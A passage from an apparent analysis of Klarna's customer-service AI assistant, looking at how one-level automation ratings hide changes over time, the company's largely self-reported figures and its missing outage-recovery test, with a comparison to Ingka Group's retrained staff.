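A single level would have hidden that change. Suppose an assessor had rated the most common chats, which the assistant presumably finishes without a person, at level 8. The rating would have been the same in February 2024, when Klarna was celebrating its savings, in May 2025, when its chief executive regretted the loss of quality, and in 2026, when it was recruiting again. It would also have covered only the customers who were easiest to help. Someone with a complicated dispute depends mainly on the fifth entry, and Klarna has published very little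 about it.

Klarna's record is thin because nearly every number in it comes from the company, its supplier or its chief executive. Fortune (2024) and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot* repeated the early claims with some commentary, but that doesn't make the figures independent. The case is still worth including because a company rarely admits that a handover went too far, and because the gaps in the record show what an investor or regulator would have to ask for.

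The missing recovery test matters most. If Klarna's assistant stopped, the number of chats reaching people would immediately triple, based on the 2024 figures. Klarna may have contractors who could take them, but no published test shows it. The International Business Times UK describes a different choice at Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores. Ingka's chatbot handles about 47 percent of customer inquiries, and the company retrained many of the affected employees as interior design advisers. In a long outage, Ingka could ask some of them to answer customers again, at least for the first few years, while they still remember how.
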